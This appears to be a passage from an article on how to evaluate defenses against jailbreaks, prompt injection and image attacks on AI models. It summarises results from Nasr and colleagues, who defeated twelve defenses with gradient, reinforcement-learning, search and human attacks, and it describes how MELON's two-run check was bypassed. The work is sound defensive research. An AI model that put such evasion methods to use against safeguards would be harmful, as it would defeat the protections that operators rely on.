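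Another of their attacks hides a malicious request in harmless text. Its overall success rate rose from 0.48% with five parts of harmless text to 3.12% with 50 and 3.82% with 100, the most they tried. The rate was still rising at that point, so 3.82% isn't the attack's limit. It is also well above the 1.41% maximum in the paper's introduction, a figure that matches the best result for optimized text alone. At 3.82% per attempt, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

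VLMShield may still be a useful filter. Its informed test covers text, images and both together, and is more thorough than those in most papers on multimodal defenses. But the results only show how VLMShield did against four strategies, so they don't support the claim of a general limit below 4%.

### Four ways to search for an attack

In the broadest recent test of this kind, which covered text, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported near-zero attack success rates. They describe all their attacks as the same loop, which proposes candidate inputs, scores them against the defended system, selects the best and updates the method that makes the proposals. PGD also fits this description, using the gradient to make the next proposal.

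They used four versions of the loop:

- Gradient attacks estimate which change to the input would help and convert it into real words.
- In reinforcement learning, a language model writes candidate attacks, receives a score for each and has its weights adjusted to write better ones.
- Search keeps a population of attacks, and a language model suggests variations on the most successful.
- Human red-teamers try to get past the defense themselves. More than 500 people took part in an online competition.

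Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defenses, choosing for each the attack they thought most likely to work. They almost completely defeated the three prompting defenses.

| Defense | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Training against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Training against planted instructions | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
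| MetaSecAlign | Training against planted instructions | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filter | Search | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate filter | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Test with a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Second run with a hidden prompt | Search | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge |

The tests differ from row to row, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defenses. They show that testing with a fixed set of attacks can reveal little about a defense's weaknesses. MetaSecAlign let through 2% of attacks on a standard benchmark, but 96% here.

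MELON was easier to defeat when the attacker knew how it worked. It runs an agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless task. MELON raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times, because the instruction must then have come from the outside data. The search succeeded 76% of the time without information about this design. When the attacker knew the design, the search soon found instructions that took effect only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

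Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense shouldn't count as secure if an attacker with a cluster of GPUs can beat it in a day. They acknowledge that a filter has some value if it stops casual attackers, so an operator may still care how much effort an attack takes. In that case, the tester should report the number of queries or hours needed, rather than a success rate under an arbitrary limit.

### People and automated attackers

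Nasr and colleagues compared their automated search with the human participants on a subset of the scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them, despite limited feedback from the system. This comparison favors the humans because it compares hundreds of people with different ideas to one program. Language models write the proposals in both the search and the reinforcement-learning attack, so these attacks should improve as the models do, and the human lead may already be smaller than it was in 2025.

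Developers can repeat automated attacks after every change to a system, but they then risk adjusting the defense until it beats that particular attacker. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating their attacks as a target. Adversarial training carries the same risk, and Carlini and colleagues advise against testing only with the attack used in training. A sensible precaution is to keep at least one attack method, or one team of human testers, away from the developers until the defense is finished.

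Programs matter more for pixel attacks than for text attacks, because nobody can adjust 338,688 color values by hand and PGD is more reliable than any of the automated text attacks. People are more useful for deciding what PGD should optimize. They can notice that a detector ignores part of the image, or that a scorer and a model share an encoder, and change the loss accordingly. They can also think of printed messages and misleading scenes that no small perturbation would produce. A system that accepts both pictures and text needs all of these tests, including some in which the attacker controls both inputs.
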